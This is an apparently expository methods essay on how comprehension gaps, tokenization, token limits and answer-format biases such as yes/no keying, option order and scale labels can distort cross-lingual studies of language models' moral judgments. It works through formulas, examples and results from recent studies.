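A native speaker may write a flawless dilemma in Swahili, and a model that reads Swahili poorly can still misjudge it. A simple formula shows how far this distorts a comparison with English. Let c be the share of items that the model understands in Swahili. On those items, its verdict differs from its English verdict at a rate d, the true disagreement. On the items it misunderstands, the two verdicts differ at a rate g. The study then observes

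observed disagreement = c·d + (1 − c)·g

Suppose the model understands 80% of the items (c = 0.8) and has the same values in both languages (d = 0). If it picks between two verdicts with equal probability whenever it doesn't understand an item (g = 0.5), the study finds 10% disagreement that has nothing to do with values.

Now suppose the values do differ, with d = 0.3, and the model answers "acceptable" when it is confused. If that is also its English verdict on nine out of ten of the items that confuse it, then g is only 0.1 and the observed disagreement is 26%, less than the real 30%.

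Subtracting d from both sides gives the error directly:

observed − d = (1 − c)(g − d)

Weak comprehension therefore mimics a value difference when g is larger than d, and masks one when g is smaller. The size of this effect depends on both how often a model is confused and how it responds when confused. If the observed disagreement is 26% and c is known to be 0.8, but g is unknown, the true rate d could be anywhere from 7.5% to 32.5%.

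The formula assumes that comprehension is unrelated to d, so that the model's values would differ as often on the items it misunderstands as on the others. This may well be false, because dilemmas about inheritance or the duties of in-laws are often long and full of conditions, and values can also be expected to vary on them. Suppose that, if the model understood every item, its verdicts would differ on 20% of the items it actually understands and 70% of those it doesn't. The true disagreement is still 30%, but with g = 0.1 the observed disagreement is only 18%. The formula also assumes that the model understands everything in English, and that it understands each item either fully or not at all.

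If the model guesses in Swahili but gives the same English verdict on every run, subtracting the same-language baseline removes only half of the false disagreement, as with the identical Slovene answer options. If it instead answers "acceptable" whenever it doesn't understand the Swahili, its answers are the same on every run, and subtracting the baseline removes none of the false disagreement.

### How much comprehension models lose

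In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) measured the loss by giving five recent models 150 articles in 18 languages and asking questions about each one. The articles came from an online library of Jehovah's Witnesses publications, which human translators produce in very many languages. The questions and answers were always in English, so only the language of the article changed.

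Open-ended answers were scored with Token-F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.456 for English articles and 0.078 lower for the 16 main comparison languages, a relative drop of about 17%. The drop ranged from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest English score. A model's English score is therefore a poor guide to how much its score drops in other languages.

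Most of the loss already appeared in Portuguese, where scores were 0.061 below English even though the language has plenty of text online. Swahili lost less, about 0.045, and Ayacucho Quechua lost about 0.12. Researchers can't infer how well a model comprehends a language from the language's size, so they need to test it.

The score probably exaggerates the gap with English, though. A model that reads the English article can copy its wording, which the reference answer is likely to share. A model that reads the Portuguese version has to translate, and loses points if it writes "physician" where the reference has "doctor". Scoring by meaning reduced this penalty, but a gap remained. The problem has less effect on the difference between Portuguese and the other languages, 0.016 on average, because the model has to translate from all of them. On yes/no questions, where wording can't matter,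 accuracy fell by only 2.4 percentage points, but a model can often answer those correctly without following the text closely.

The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but human ratings don't settle how large the loss is. Raters' agreement was close to chance when they scored how adequate an answer was (0.072) and which facts it contained (0.154), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Direct comparisons worked somewhat better, and raters preferred the answer based on the better-resourced language in 85 of 138 decisive choices (62%).

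The 17% is not a suitable value for the share of misunderstood items in the formula, because token-F1 gives partial credit. For example, a score of 0.456 in English doesn't mean that the models misunderstood more than half of the English articles.

The kind of error matters for moral items too. In a sample chosen to include many cases of loss, a language model labelled 22.9% of the non-English answers as incomplete and only 1.5% as contradicting the reference. Human raters chose the same label less than half the time, so the figures are rough. If the figures are approximately right, a model is more likely to miss that a father agreed *reluctantly* to move into a care home than to mistake his agreement for a refusal. Such an omission could easily change a verdict, but none of the questions asked for one, so the effect on answers about values is inferred.

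Tests on familiar texts may understate the loss. The gap was 0.076 for articles published before a model's training data ended and 0.086 for later ones, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. If the difference is real, tests on famous dilemmas would overstate how well a model understands new ones.

### High agreement from a model that understands nothing

Consistent answers across languages don't prove that a model understands the questions. For *MUBENCH*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to translate widely used English tests into 60 other languages and measured how often a model picked the same answer to a question in two languages. More accurate models were generally more consistent, partly because two correct answers always agree. If a model is right 90% of the time in each of two languages, and its errors are independent and spread evenly over three wrong options,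 its answers agree 81% of the time. At 60% accuracy, they agree 41% of the time.

Value items have no right answer to make a model's responses converge, so a model with full comprehension of an item in both languages may still answer it differently in each. The link between accuracy and consistency therefore doesn't show that better comprehension would make value answers more consistent.

Some exceptions to the pattern are more useful here. In MultiNLI, one of the tests, the model judges whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. The table shows accuracy across all languages and the average agreement between pairs of languages.

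| Model (before instruction training) | Accuracy | Agreement between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.7% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 34.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.5% | 42.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.5% | 84.7% |

The smallest model does no better than chance, yet its answers are more consistent across languages than the best model's. It probably gives the same answer to nearly every question, whatever the language, so raw agreement is as misleading here as in value studies.

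Dividing agreement by average accuracy, as Han and colleagues do to compare pairs of languages, would make this worse. The smallest model would score about 2.6 and the two largest about 1.0. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is much better at detecting a model that gives the same answer to every question. But it can't detect a model that follows a superficial cue that survives translation, such as which option is longest.

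### Moral items with an answer key

Moral judgment tests with agreed answers come closer to value studies. In *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used such items to test models that are now old. GPT-4 gave the labelled answer to 96.5% of short scenarios in English and 86.7% in Vietnamese. For the much smaller Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 65.2%.

They had removed scenarios with ambiguous moral content, so misreading is a more likely cause of the drop than different values, though translation errors could also contribute. The result is direct evidence that moral answers get worse in a weaker language. It doesn't show how much of the decline comes from comprehension, because nobody asked the models what had happened in the stories. (Zhou and colleagues also treat statistically non-significant differences between languages as a sign of inconsistency,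 which they are not.)

Newer models still show large gaps. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of 14 languages labelled answers to questions about public issues as appropriate or inappropriate in their values. Ten leading models then judged the same answers, first with only a definition of the task and then with a rubric of checks, such as whether an answer leaves out important viewpoints. An answer that failed any check counted as inappropriate.

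The rubric raised accuracy for every model and narrowed the gap between the best and worst language for seven of the ten. For GPT-5.2 the gap shrank from 26.4 percentage points to 15.5, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16.3 to 10.6. It widened for Qwen-3.5-Plus (13.4 to 17.7), Kimi-K2.6 (9.4 to 13.0) and GLM-5.1 (11.6 to 18.9).

The rubric made the seven models stricter. Without it, GPT-5.2 correctly judged 92% of the appropriate answers and 58% of the inappropriate ones; with it, the model correctly judged 37% and 95%. Each language also had its own items. For both reasons, the results don't establish that the rubric cleared up a partial misunderstanding of the task in the models' weaker languages.

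Suppose those rates were the same in every language, but 50% of the answers were inappropriate in one language and 80% in another. Without the rubric, accuracy would be 75% in the first language and 64% in the second. With it, accuracy would be 66% and 83%. The gap between the languages would change in size and direction even though language had no effect. The actual results look somewhat like this. With the rubric, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 83% to 68% in Spanish and rose from 57% to 79% in Chinese. To test whether clearer instructions help comprehension, a study should therefore use parallel items and report errors on appropriate and inappropriate answers separately.

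### Building a comprehension control

A comprehension control is a set of questions about the facts of an item, separate from any judgment of them. For example, five questions could serve as the control for this dilemma: "Amina lends her brother Juma money for his shop. He promises to repay her before her daughter's school fees are due. When the date comes, he pays a supplier first so as not to lose the shop, and the girl misses a term. Was Juma wrong?"

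| Fact tested | Question | Correct answer | How missing it could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Who lent the money? | Amina | Juma looks like the lender, not the debtor |
| To whom | Whom did Juma pay first? | The supplier | Juma seems to have kept his promise |
| Condition | By when had he promised to repay Amina? | Before the fees were due | The delay looks harmless |
| Consequence | What happened to Amina's daughter? | She missed a term | Nobody seems to have suffered |
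| Intention | Why did he pay the supplier first? | To keep the shop | He seems careless or selfish |

The model should answer these factual questions in a different session from the value question. Asking first what happened to the daughter draws attention to the harm and could make the verdict harsher. A factual question also needs its own session if its wording gives away the answer to another one. For example, "Whom did Juma pay first?" reveals that he paid someone before Amina.

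The team can keep the factual questions and their answers in English, as da Silva and Eicher do, so that a failure must come from reading the story. But the value question is in Swahili, and the model may follow the story and still misunderstand the Swahili word for "wrong". The team should also ask the factual questions in Swahili, and test the answer words on cases with an obvious verdict. If the model does well with English questions and badly with Swahili ones, the problem is with the Swahili questions or with writing answers in Swahili.

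A control that asks only who the story is about will pass a model that overlooked the deadline. The questions should cover the details that the verdict depends on and be about equally hard in each language. Native speakers can check the difficulty by answering the questions themselves. If Swahili speakers overlook the deadline more often than English speakers do, the Swahili text needs revision before researchers attribute a model's errors to the model.

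Models can often guess the answers to comprehension questions without reading the text. In a small test, da Silva and Eicher asked four models 36 of their questions without the article, and the average score was 0.285. Supplying the article raised it by 0.147 in English, 0.087 in Portuguese and only 0.006 in Fon, a West African language. The Fon articles were almost useless to the models, though the raw scores would have suggested some comprehension.

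A team should likewise ask its factual questions without the story and replace those that models can guess. Unexpected facts help. If stories usually have a father lending money to a son, a sister lending it to her brother is harder to guess. The remaining guesses can then be subtracted. With s as the share of correct answers with the story and r the share without it,

c = (s − r) / (1 − r)

If a model gets 85% right with the story and 25% without it, c is 0.8. This estimate treats comprehension as all-or-nothing, as the formula for disagreement does.

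The comprehension questions should avoid words that contain a judgment. For example, they should ask "Did Juma repay his sister on time?" rather than "Did Juma betray his sister?", which tests values. Whoever scores the replies needs a list of accepted answers fixed in advance and shouldn't see the model's verdict. Raters in the comprehension study agreed little on whether an answer was adequate, so short factual answers are much safer than general impressions.

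The team also has to decide in advance what counts as understanding an item. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each of five independent facts right, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. Requiring a perfect score would then exclude nearly a quarter of the items because of occasional slips.

### What filtering leaves behind

Researchers can keep only the items that the model understood in both languages. This removes many false disagreements, but the remaining items are easier and may not represent the original set.

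Suppose a study has 60 short dilemmas and 40 complicated ones, and the model understands 95% of the short ones in Swahili but only half of the complicated ones. If it understood them all, its values would differ across languages on 10% of the short dilemmas and 40% of the complicated ones, or 22% overall. If its answers to misunderstood dilemmas disagree half the time, the measured disagreement is about 25%, which is too high. Removing the misunderstood dilemmas leaves 57 short and 20 complicated ones and lowers the measured disagreement to about 18%, which is too low.

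Reweighting can correct this. The team calculates the disagreement rate separately for the short and the complicated items that passed, then combines the two rates in the original proportions: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%. This works only if, within each type, the items the model understood are as likely to reveal a value difference as those it didn't. The team should sort the items by features it can see beforehand, such as length, number of people and number of conditions.

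Keeping only the items that a model understands in every language also becomes impractical with many languages. If a model understands every item in English and 80% of the items in each of seven other languages, and its failures in one language are independent of its failures in the others, only 21% of the items pass in all eight. Filtering each pair of languages separately is better. When comparing several models, researchers should also report results on the items that all of them understood. Otherwise, models with weaker comprehension will be judged on easier dilemmas than models with stronger comprehension.

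Reporting disagreement separately for each level of comprehension helps show whether misunderstanding explains it. If verdicts differ on 30% of the items where the model missed a fact but only at the baseline rate where it missed none, poor comprehension is the likely explanation. If they differ just as often on items with perfect comprehension scores, a difference in values becomes more plausible, provided the translation and wording have also been checked. Agarwal and colleagues argued for value bias because the effect varied between dilemmas. They could have tested whether it was larger in dilemmas the models had misread.

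Adding solved examples to the prompt is a risky alternative to dropping items. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) found that examples made Llama 4 Maverick worse at topic classification in all four Slavic languages tested, by 3.8 percentage points in Czech and 15.7 in Russian. Most other models improved or changed little. If examples affected value items similarly, adding them to improve comprehension could itself create a difference between languages.

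### Counting tokens

Fertility (F), the average number of tokens per word, depends on the model as well as the language, because tokenizers split the same word differently. The Ukrainian word for "responsibility", transliterated as *vidpovidalnist*, becomes four tokens in Llama 3.3 (vid, povid, al, nist) and nine in Qwen3 (v, i, d, pov, i, d, aln, i, st). Llama's tokens largely follow the parts that make up the word, while Qwen3 has to assemble it almost from single letters.

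On parallel news texts, Ovcharov found that fertility, the number of tokens per word, averaged 1.23 in English, 1.46 in Spanish, 2.66 in Ukrainian and 3.09 in Greek across six tokenizers. The choice of model can matter as much as the language. Fertility in Greek ranged from 2.29 for Llama 4 Maverick to 5.73 for Qwen3. Researchers therefore have to measure fertility with the tokenizer of each model they test.

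Comparing fertility (tokens per word) across languages is misleading when their words carry different amounts of meaning. Swahili *nitakuambia* means "I will tell you". If a tokenizer splits it into four pieces and keeps each English word whole, fertility is 4 in Swahili and 1 in English, although both versions have four tokens. Dividing the number of tokens in the translation by the number in the English original measures length better. It also avoids having to count words in languages that don't put spaces between them, such as Chinese.

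### What the regressions can and cannot show

High fertility goes together with low accuracy. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested models on exam questions that human translators had put into 16 African languages. For each of ten models and five subjects, they fitted a straight line:

accuracy = α + β·F

A negative slope β means that languages with more tokens per word had lower accuracy. All 50 slopes were negative, and 24 were statistically significant at the 5% level. After correction for multiple testing, 12 remained significant. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. The slope was steepest for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics and practically zero for DeepSeek R1 on a set of general facts.

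All fifty slopes are negative, but they are weaker evidence than fifty independent results would be, because the same languages appear in every regression. If models know little Wolof, for example, their accuracy in Wolof will be lower in all five subjects, which will tilt all the lines the same way. Each regression also uses fewer than twenty languages.

Training data is the main confound, as Lundin and colleagues acknowledge. A language with little text gets few whole-word entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so its fertility is high. The model also has less text to learn from, so its accuracy in that language is low. The regression would therefore show a negative slope even if splitting words did no harm.

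Further evidence suggests that training matters more than fertility alone. In the comprehension study, the correlation across languages between token count relative to English and loss of comprehension was 0.455. It dropped to 0.100 after da Silva and Eicher controlled for a six-level ranking of how much digital material each language has. With only 16 languages, the study can't rule out a moderate effect of tokenization. Da Silva and Eicher also used one tokenizer for all languages instead of the five models' own tokenizers.

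The other result comes from Lundin and colleagues' data, where DeepSeek V3 scored 34 points lower in the African languages than in English, and DeepSeek R1 scored 23 points lower. The two models share a base model and have nearly the same tokenizer, but R1 has further training in reasoning. R1's gap was about a third smaller with no meaningful change in fertility, so how a model handles fragmented words evidently depends on its training.

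These studies used questions with right answers, so they don't directly show that fertility affects answers to value questions. Inferring such an effect assumes that splitting words into more tokens weakens comprehension and that weaker comprehension changes the model's verdicts. The evidence for the first assumption is a correlation with an obvious confound, and the second depends on how a model answers questions it comprehends poorly.

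An experiment could test the effect of tokenization by holding the language fixed. With an openly downloadable model, researchers can supply the tokens themselves, so they could split the words in English dilemmas into smaller pieces from the model's own vocabulary until English reaches, for instance, the 2.66 tokens per word of Ukrainian. The text stays identical, so any change in the verdicts beyond the same-language baseline comes from the splitting. The result would probably overstate the problem, because the model has always seen Ukrainian words split this way but has rarely seen English ones like that. If the verdicts still hardly change, tokenization is a poor explanation for differences between languages.

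### Longer sequences and token limits

Token limits have a more certain effect, because they can cut off part of the answer. At the average fertilities above, a limit of 500 tokens allows about 407 words in English but 188 in Ukrainian. The same content takes somewhat fewer words in Ukrainian, but this makes up for only part of the difference. If a model explains its view before giving a verdict, the limit cuts off the verdict first. A scoring program that searches the incomplete reply for "wrong" or "acceptable" may then record a word from the discussion of the opposing side as the verdict.

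Khandelwal and colleagues had to drop Arabic because of incomplete replies. A fixed token limit also allows less written reasoning in some languages than in others. Researchers should set limits far above the longest reply in a pilot and report the share of replies cut off in each language. They should never treat a cut-off reply as a refusal or a neutral answer.

Input limits matter less for a single dilemma, which takes up a tiny part of a current model's context window, but they can still matter with small models or prompts that contain a whole questionnaire. If the software silently cuts off overlong prompts, the Greek version of a questionnaire can lose its last items while the English version still fits.

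A longer sequence might also weaken comprehension by putting more tokens between a condition and the question that depends on it. The available results don't support this as the main cause. For 40 of the articles, da Silva and Eicher supplied only the paragraphs relevant to each question. The texts were much shorter, but the gap with English grew from 0.118 to 0.146. Length may still weaken comprehension in some cases, but a model may not understand even a short dilemma equally well in every language.

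Zhou and colleagues' results on moral scenarios support the same conclusion. Accuracy was lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, but the gap between English and Vietnamese was smaller on paragraphs for all five models. On the longest dilemmas, the gap was 5.5 points for GPT-4 and 36.1 for Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model. Those dilemmas also stated moral principles and had three possible answers, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of changing the task.

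A direct test would be to add irrelevant sentences, such as a description of the weather, to the English dilemma until it has as many tokens as the translation. If the extra tokens change the model's verdicts in English, length is a confound for that model.

### Answer words that split into several tokens

Studies that read probabilities directly face a further problem if the answers have different numbers of tokens in different languages. Suppose the Swahili options are "Ni sawa" ("It is fine") and "Ni kosa" ("It is wrong"). A program that reads only the first token gets "Ni" for both and can't tell them apart. The same program works in English if the options are "Fine" and "Wrong", because their first tokens differ.

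Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer solves this, but many programs then correct for length, usually by taking the geometric mean per token. For an answer of n tokens with a total probability P, this is P^(1/n). The correction can reverse the result. Suppose "acceptable" is one token with a probability of 0.4, and "unacceptable" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 1 and 1, because once the word has begun there is only one way to finish it. "Acceptable" has the higher total probability, 0.4 against 0.3, but after the correction "unacceptable" has the higher score, 0.67 against 0.4. In a language where both words are single tokens, the correction changes nothing, so the study records a difference in values that comes from the tokenizer.

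The safest method is to calculate each complete answer's total probability, without a length correction, and divide it by the sum for all permitted answers. In the example, this gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%. Before the study starts, the team should print the tokens of every answer word in every language, including any leading space. It should also let the model answer a sample of items freely and compare those answers with the calculated preferences.

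These distortions follow from the arithmetic, but none of the fertility studies measured how often they change a model's answer to a question about values. Labelling the answer options with letters such as A and B avoids most of the problem because these letters are usually single tokens in every language, though a model may favour one letter regardless of the answer it stands for.

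## How the answer format changes the apparent judgment

A study can record the opposite of a model's judgment even when the model understands the story and gives a clear one-word answer. Suppose a researcher asks, "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" and the model replies "Yes". In English this can mean either "I agree" or "That's right, I don't". In Japanese, answering a neutral question of this kind with *hai* ("yes") confirms the negative, so the speaker doesn't agree. German and French have a third word for rejecting the negative, *doch* and *si* respectively, which here would mean "On the contrary, I do agree."

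A scoring program that counts every "yes" as agreement can create a false difference between languages, because a model that disagrees with Finn in both may begin its English reply with "no" and its Japanese reply with "yes". The program can also hide a real difference, because a model that disagrees with Finn in English and agrees with him in Japanese may begin both replies with "no".

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, criticizes an earlier study that turned survey questions into yes/no questions by adding phrases such as "don't you agree".

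### Reading the same reply twice

The main multilingual evidence comes from *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026). The researchers gave eight models short moral stories in six languages and collected 1.1 million replies. English, Chinese, German and Japanese had up to 105 stories each, and Korean and French had 45. The stories ranged from acceptable acts to clear violations. The researchers machine-translated the stories but wrote the questions and instructions separately in each language.

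Some questions were plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?"), some were negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"), and some offered an alternative ("wrong or right?" or "wrong, or not?"). Depending on the condition, the model had to reply with a sentence of any form, a sentence starting with a verdict word, a sentence starting with yes or no, or a letter standing for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did".

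Huang and colleagues then read the same yes/no replies in two ways. First, they applied a fixed rule to the opening word alone. "Yes" affirmed the term in the question (here "wrong"), "no" affirmed its opposite, and *doch* and *si* counted as "yes". Second, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to classify what the whole sentence asserted. Each reading gave every story an average score, and a model's scores for all the stories in one language form its *profile*. The table compares the two readings across the 48 combinations of model and language.

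| | Plain question | Negative question |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two profiles (median) | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Difference in a story's score (median) | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Replies on which the two readings disagree (mean) | 3.3% | 31.3% |

The models' judgments hardly changed. After negative questions, the profiles from whole sentences still had a median correlation of 0.94 with those from free sentences, where the model didn't have to say yes or no. But the meaning of the opening word changed by very different amounts across combinations. In the middle 80%, the correlation between the two readings ranged from −0.10 to 0.94.

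Knowing how people use "yes" in a language doesn't solve the problem, because the models' usage also depended on the construction. The table shows how often the fixed rule matched the model's own sentence, averaged over the eight models.

| Type of negative question | English | French | German | Japanese | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 99% | 97% | 97% | 80% | 77% | 96% |
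| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 97% | 91% | 58% | – | 41% | 21% |
| "Do you not agree with it?" | 22% | 78% | 59% | 42% | 42% | 47% |

After "Do you not agree?", the models mostly used "yes" in English to mean that they didn't agree, although linguists usually describe English "yes" as affirming the positive statement. In Japanese, where linguists usually describe "yes" as confirming the negative, the models differed from one another. When the question was "Do you not oppose it?", three models clearly favoured one usage and three the other. A study that asked "Wasn't it wrong?" in English and Chinese and scored only the first word would get 3% of the verdicts backwards in English and 79% in Chinese.

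These figures depend on the judge, which was also one of the eight models under test. Two other models agreed with its readings on 95.5% and 97.2% of the replies they checked, and native readers agreed on 95.5% of 400 replies in Chinese, English, German and Japanese. Nobody checked the Korean or French replies by hand. The native readers never reversed a verdict; all 18 disagreements were over replies the judge had set aside as undecided, usually because they took a side and then added a reservation. If a model hedges more in Japanese than in English, this judge will discard more of its Japanese verdicts.

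Huang and colleagues also had three judges reread replies where the first word and the sentence conflicted. After negative questions, the judges' readings matched the sentence rather than the first word 93% to 96% of the time, so most of the conflicts in the 31.3% are real. After plain questions, their readings matched the sentence only about half the time, so the true conflict rate for those questions is probably closer to 2% than 3.3%. All three judges were Claude models, like the original judge, and may share some of its errors.

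### How similar a model is to itself in another language

Huang and colleagues also asked whether one model in two languages is more consistent than two models in one language. With plain questions and letter answers, a story's score (from 0 to 1) differed on average by 0.10 between two languages for the same model and by 0.15 between two models in the same language. The profiles correlated at 0.88 between languages and 0.81 between models.

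To remove what the models had in common, they subtracted the average score of all the models for each story in each language. They then subtracted each model's own average in each language and looked for the closest match to each of the 48 profiles. For 39 profiles, the closest match was the same model in another language. Chance would produce about 5 such matches (48 × 5/47), because five of the 47 possible matches for each profile come from the same model.

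This is good evidence that models keep a distinctive pattern of judgment across languages. But it doesn't show that their values stay the same, because the two subtractions remove differences that a study of values is meant to detect. If all eight models judged a son more harshly in Chinese for moving his father into a care home, the first subtraction would remove that difference. The second would remove any tendency of a single model to judge every story more harshly in Chinese.

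The result also depends on the answer format. When models answered in free sentences, the closest match was the same model in only 15 cases. Huang and colleagues suggest that free sentences leave less detail to compare, since 81% of the story scores were exactly 0 or 1, compared with 49% when models answered with letters. They haven't tested this explanation.

The average difference between languages was 0.10. Switching from letters to free sentences also changed a story's score by 0.10 when the model and language stayed the same. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is a mean over pairs of languages and the second is a median over combinations of model and language, but they suggest that the answer format matters about as much as the language.

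### Separating the judgment from the habit

Questions without a negative avoid the ambiguity of answering "yes" to a negative question, but a model may still tend towards "yes" or towards "no" regardless of what is asked. Asking about each of two opposite terms, such as "right" and "wrong", lets researchers separate this tendency from the model's judgment. The choice of which term the question names is called *keying*.

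Let q₁ be the share of replies that call an act wrong when the question is "Was it wrong?", and q₂ the share that call it wrong when the question is "Was it right?". For the first question this is the share of yeses, and for the second the share of noes. Huang and colleagues define the judgment s and the keying bias b as

s = (q₁ + q₂) / 2

b = (q₁ − q₂) / 2

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives q₁ = s + b and q₂ = s − b. A model that tends to say "no" will call the act wrong less often on the first wording and more often on the second, so b is negative. This tendency cancels out of s because it shifts q₁ and q₂ in opposite directions.

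A study that asks only "Was it wrong?" in languages A and B measures

(s_A + b_A) − (s_B + b_B) = (s_A − s_B) + (b_A − b_B)

The result is the difference in judgment plus the difference in habit. The table works through two cases.

| Case | Language | Judgment s | Keying bias b | Calls it wrong when asked "Was it wrong?" | Calls it wrong when asked "Was it right?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same judgment | A | 0.6 | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
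| | B | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Different judgments | A | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| | B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the model judges the act identically in both languages, but the first wording gives a gap of 20 percentage points, and at temperature 0 the verdict would flip. In the second case, the model condemns the act more often in language A, but the first wording hides the difference by giving exactly 0.5 in both languages. Repeating the same question a hundred times wouldn't reveal either error, because the habit affects every answer the same way.

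Real models show habits of this size. With plain yes/no questions, Huang and colleagues found a preference for "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. The average b was −0.11, so models called an act wrong about 22 percentage points more often when asked whether it was right than when asked whether it was wrong. Model averages ranged from −0.05 for GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol to −0.19 for Qwen3.8-27B. Because 56% of the variation was specific to the combination of model and language, one fixed correction per model or per language won't work, and a study has to measure b for each model in each language.

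A strong habit can still produce a small b, because it has little effect on an answer that is nearly certain. Suppose a preference for "no" shifts the difference between the two answers' logits by 1. If the model is otherwise undecided, it calls the act wrong 27% of the time on one wording and 73% on the other, and b is −0.23. If it would otherwise call the act wrong 95% of the time, the same preference gives 88% and 98%, and b is only −0.05. So if a model has the same habit in English and Hindi, b will be further from zero in the language where its judgment is less certain.

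*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), an earlier, English-only study, tested ten models on twenty dilemmas, 18 of which were in the main comparison. GPT-5.4 mini, run without reasoning, was undecided or nearly so on 17 of the 18 and still showed almost no bias, so it probably has little preference for either "yes" or "no". Gemini 3 Flash also appeared nearly unbiased, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. Its answers to those three suggested two strong habits that were hidden on the other dilemmas.

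### Do models tend to agree?

People tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes, by roughly 10% according to an estimate that Braun cites. To see whether models do the same, Braun gave five models legal texts with questions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". Seven of the tasks were in English, one was in German and one was in Polish. Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, and finds no clear pattern in German or Polish.

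The published counts don't support the conclusion about English. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often a model picked the second option ("void") when a neutral question offered both options. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, which is the first option.

A simpler approach is to combine the "agree" and "disagree" versions. A consistent model answers "no" to one of the two, so half of all its answers should be "no". In English, the share of "no" answers was 51% for GPT-4o and between 35% and 40% for the other four models, which leaned towards "yes", much as people do. In Polish, all five models leaned towards "yes", with 19% to 47% "no" answers, and in German the share ranged from 33% to 57%. These figures don't show an effect of language, because German and Polish each had a single task with its own texts.

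The newer models that Huang and colleagues tested on moral stories had the opposite bias, towards answering "no". The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model, the task or both, so neither result justifies a general correction.

### Option order and words echoed from the question

Replacing yes and no with lettered statements removes the preference for "no" but introduces two others. For example, the question might be "Do you oppose what Elsa did?", with the options "Z: I oppose what Elsa did" and "W: I support what Elsa did". Huang and colleagues found that, across their six languages, models slightly preferred the option listed second, here W (by 0.05 on average), and the option that repeated the term in the question, here Z (by 0.08). For Mistral Medium 3.5, these preferences were 0.12 and 0.20.

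The next table shows how the average preferences change the answers of a model that would otherwise oppose Elsa's action 60% of the time, assuming the two effects are additive.

| Term in the question | "I oppose" listed first | "I oppose" listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "oppose" | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| "support" | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Averaging over both option orders gives 0.68 or 0.52, depending on the question's wording, and averaging over both wordings gives 0.55 or 0.65, depending on the option order. Only the average over all four versions recovers 0.60, and some studies don't use all four. Labat and colleagues, for example, put the answers in every possible order but didn't ask the questions with opposite terms.

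Huang's English results show that testing for bias in one format and then using another can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased when yes/no questions asked about both approval and opposition. The difference between the two wordings was −0.08, where 1 would mean that the model always affirmed whatever the question proposed. When neutral labels such as A and B replaced yes and no, the model showed a preference of 0.42 for affirming what was proposed, which meant approving when asked about approval and opposing when asked about opposition. In the yes/no version, a bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled this preference.

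If a team found no bias with yes/no questions, dropped the second wording and then switched to lettered answers, it would introduce a large bias. Averaging over both wordings still avoids this bias, because a preference for affirming the question shifts the two results in opposite directions.

The reasoning setting also affects the measured difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest difference in Huang's comparison, −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option listed last. With reasoning on, the total shrank by 0.70. A study should therefore use the same setting in every language and check how much the model reasoned, since some models produced no reasoning on most questions when set to low effort.

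### Rating scales

Reversing the options on a rating scale can greatly change a model's answers. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, asked 193 questions from the World Values Survey with the options in their original order and again in reverse. They converted all answers back to the original scale, running from 0 to 1. When the model answered as a member of a particular group, its average answer fell from about 0.47 in the original order to about 0.26 in reverse. A version of the model trained on posts from such groups showed a similar drop. In both cases, the model tended to pick options near the end of the list.

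This result is for English and one small model, Phi-3 Mini, and larger models may do much better. If a model behaved this way, a questionnaire that began with "strongly agree" in English and "strongly disagree" in Arabic would show a gap of about 0.2 between the languages even if language had no effect. Even with the same order everywhere, a model might be more biased toward late options in one language than in another. Williams and colleagues reversed the scale for half of their samples, which largely cancels this bias in the average answer.

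Reversing an ordered five-point scale leaves the middle option third, so a preference for the third position still looks like neutrality. If the options are unordered, researchers can rotate them until each has appeared once in every position, which takes five versions for five options.

Translating a scale's labels can also change the answers. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* used five labels, from "Does not describe me at all" to "Describes me extremely well", and machine-translated its instructions for eight languages. Native speakers checked the translations, but a correctly translated label can still cover a different range than the original.

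Suppose a model's view of a statement is 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and "describes me fairly well" begins at 60 in English. In English, the model picks the next label down. If the translated label begins at 50, the model picks "fairly well" instead, and its score rises by one point although its view is the same. This shift will appear on every item where the model's view lies between 50 and 60, and taking more samples won't remove it.

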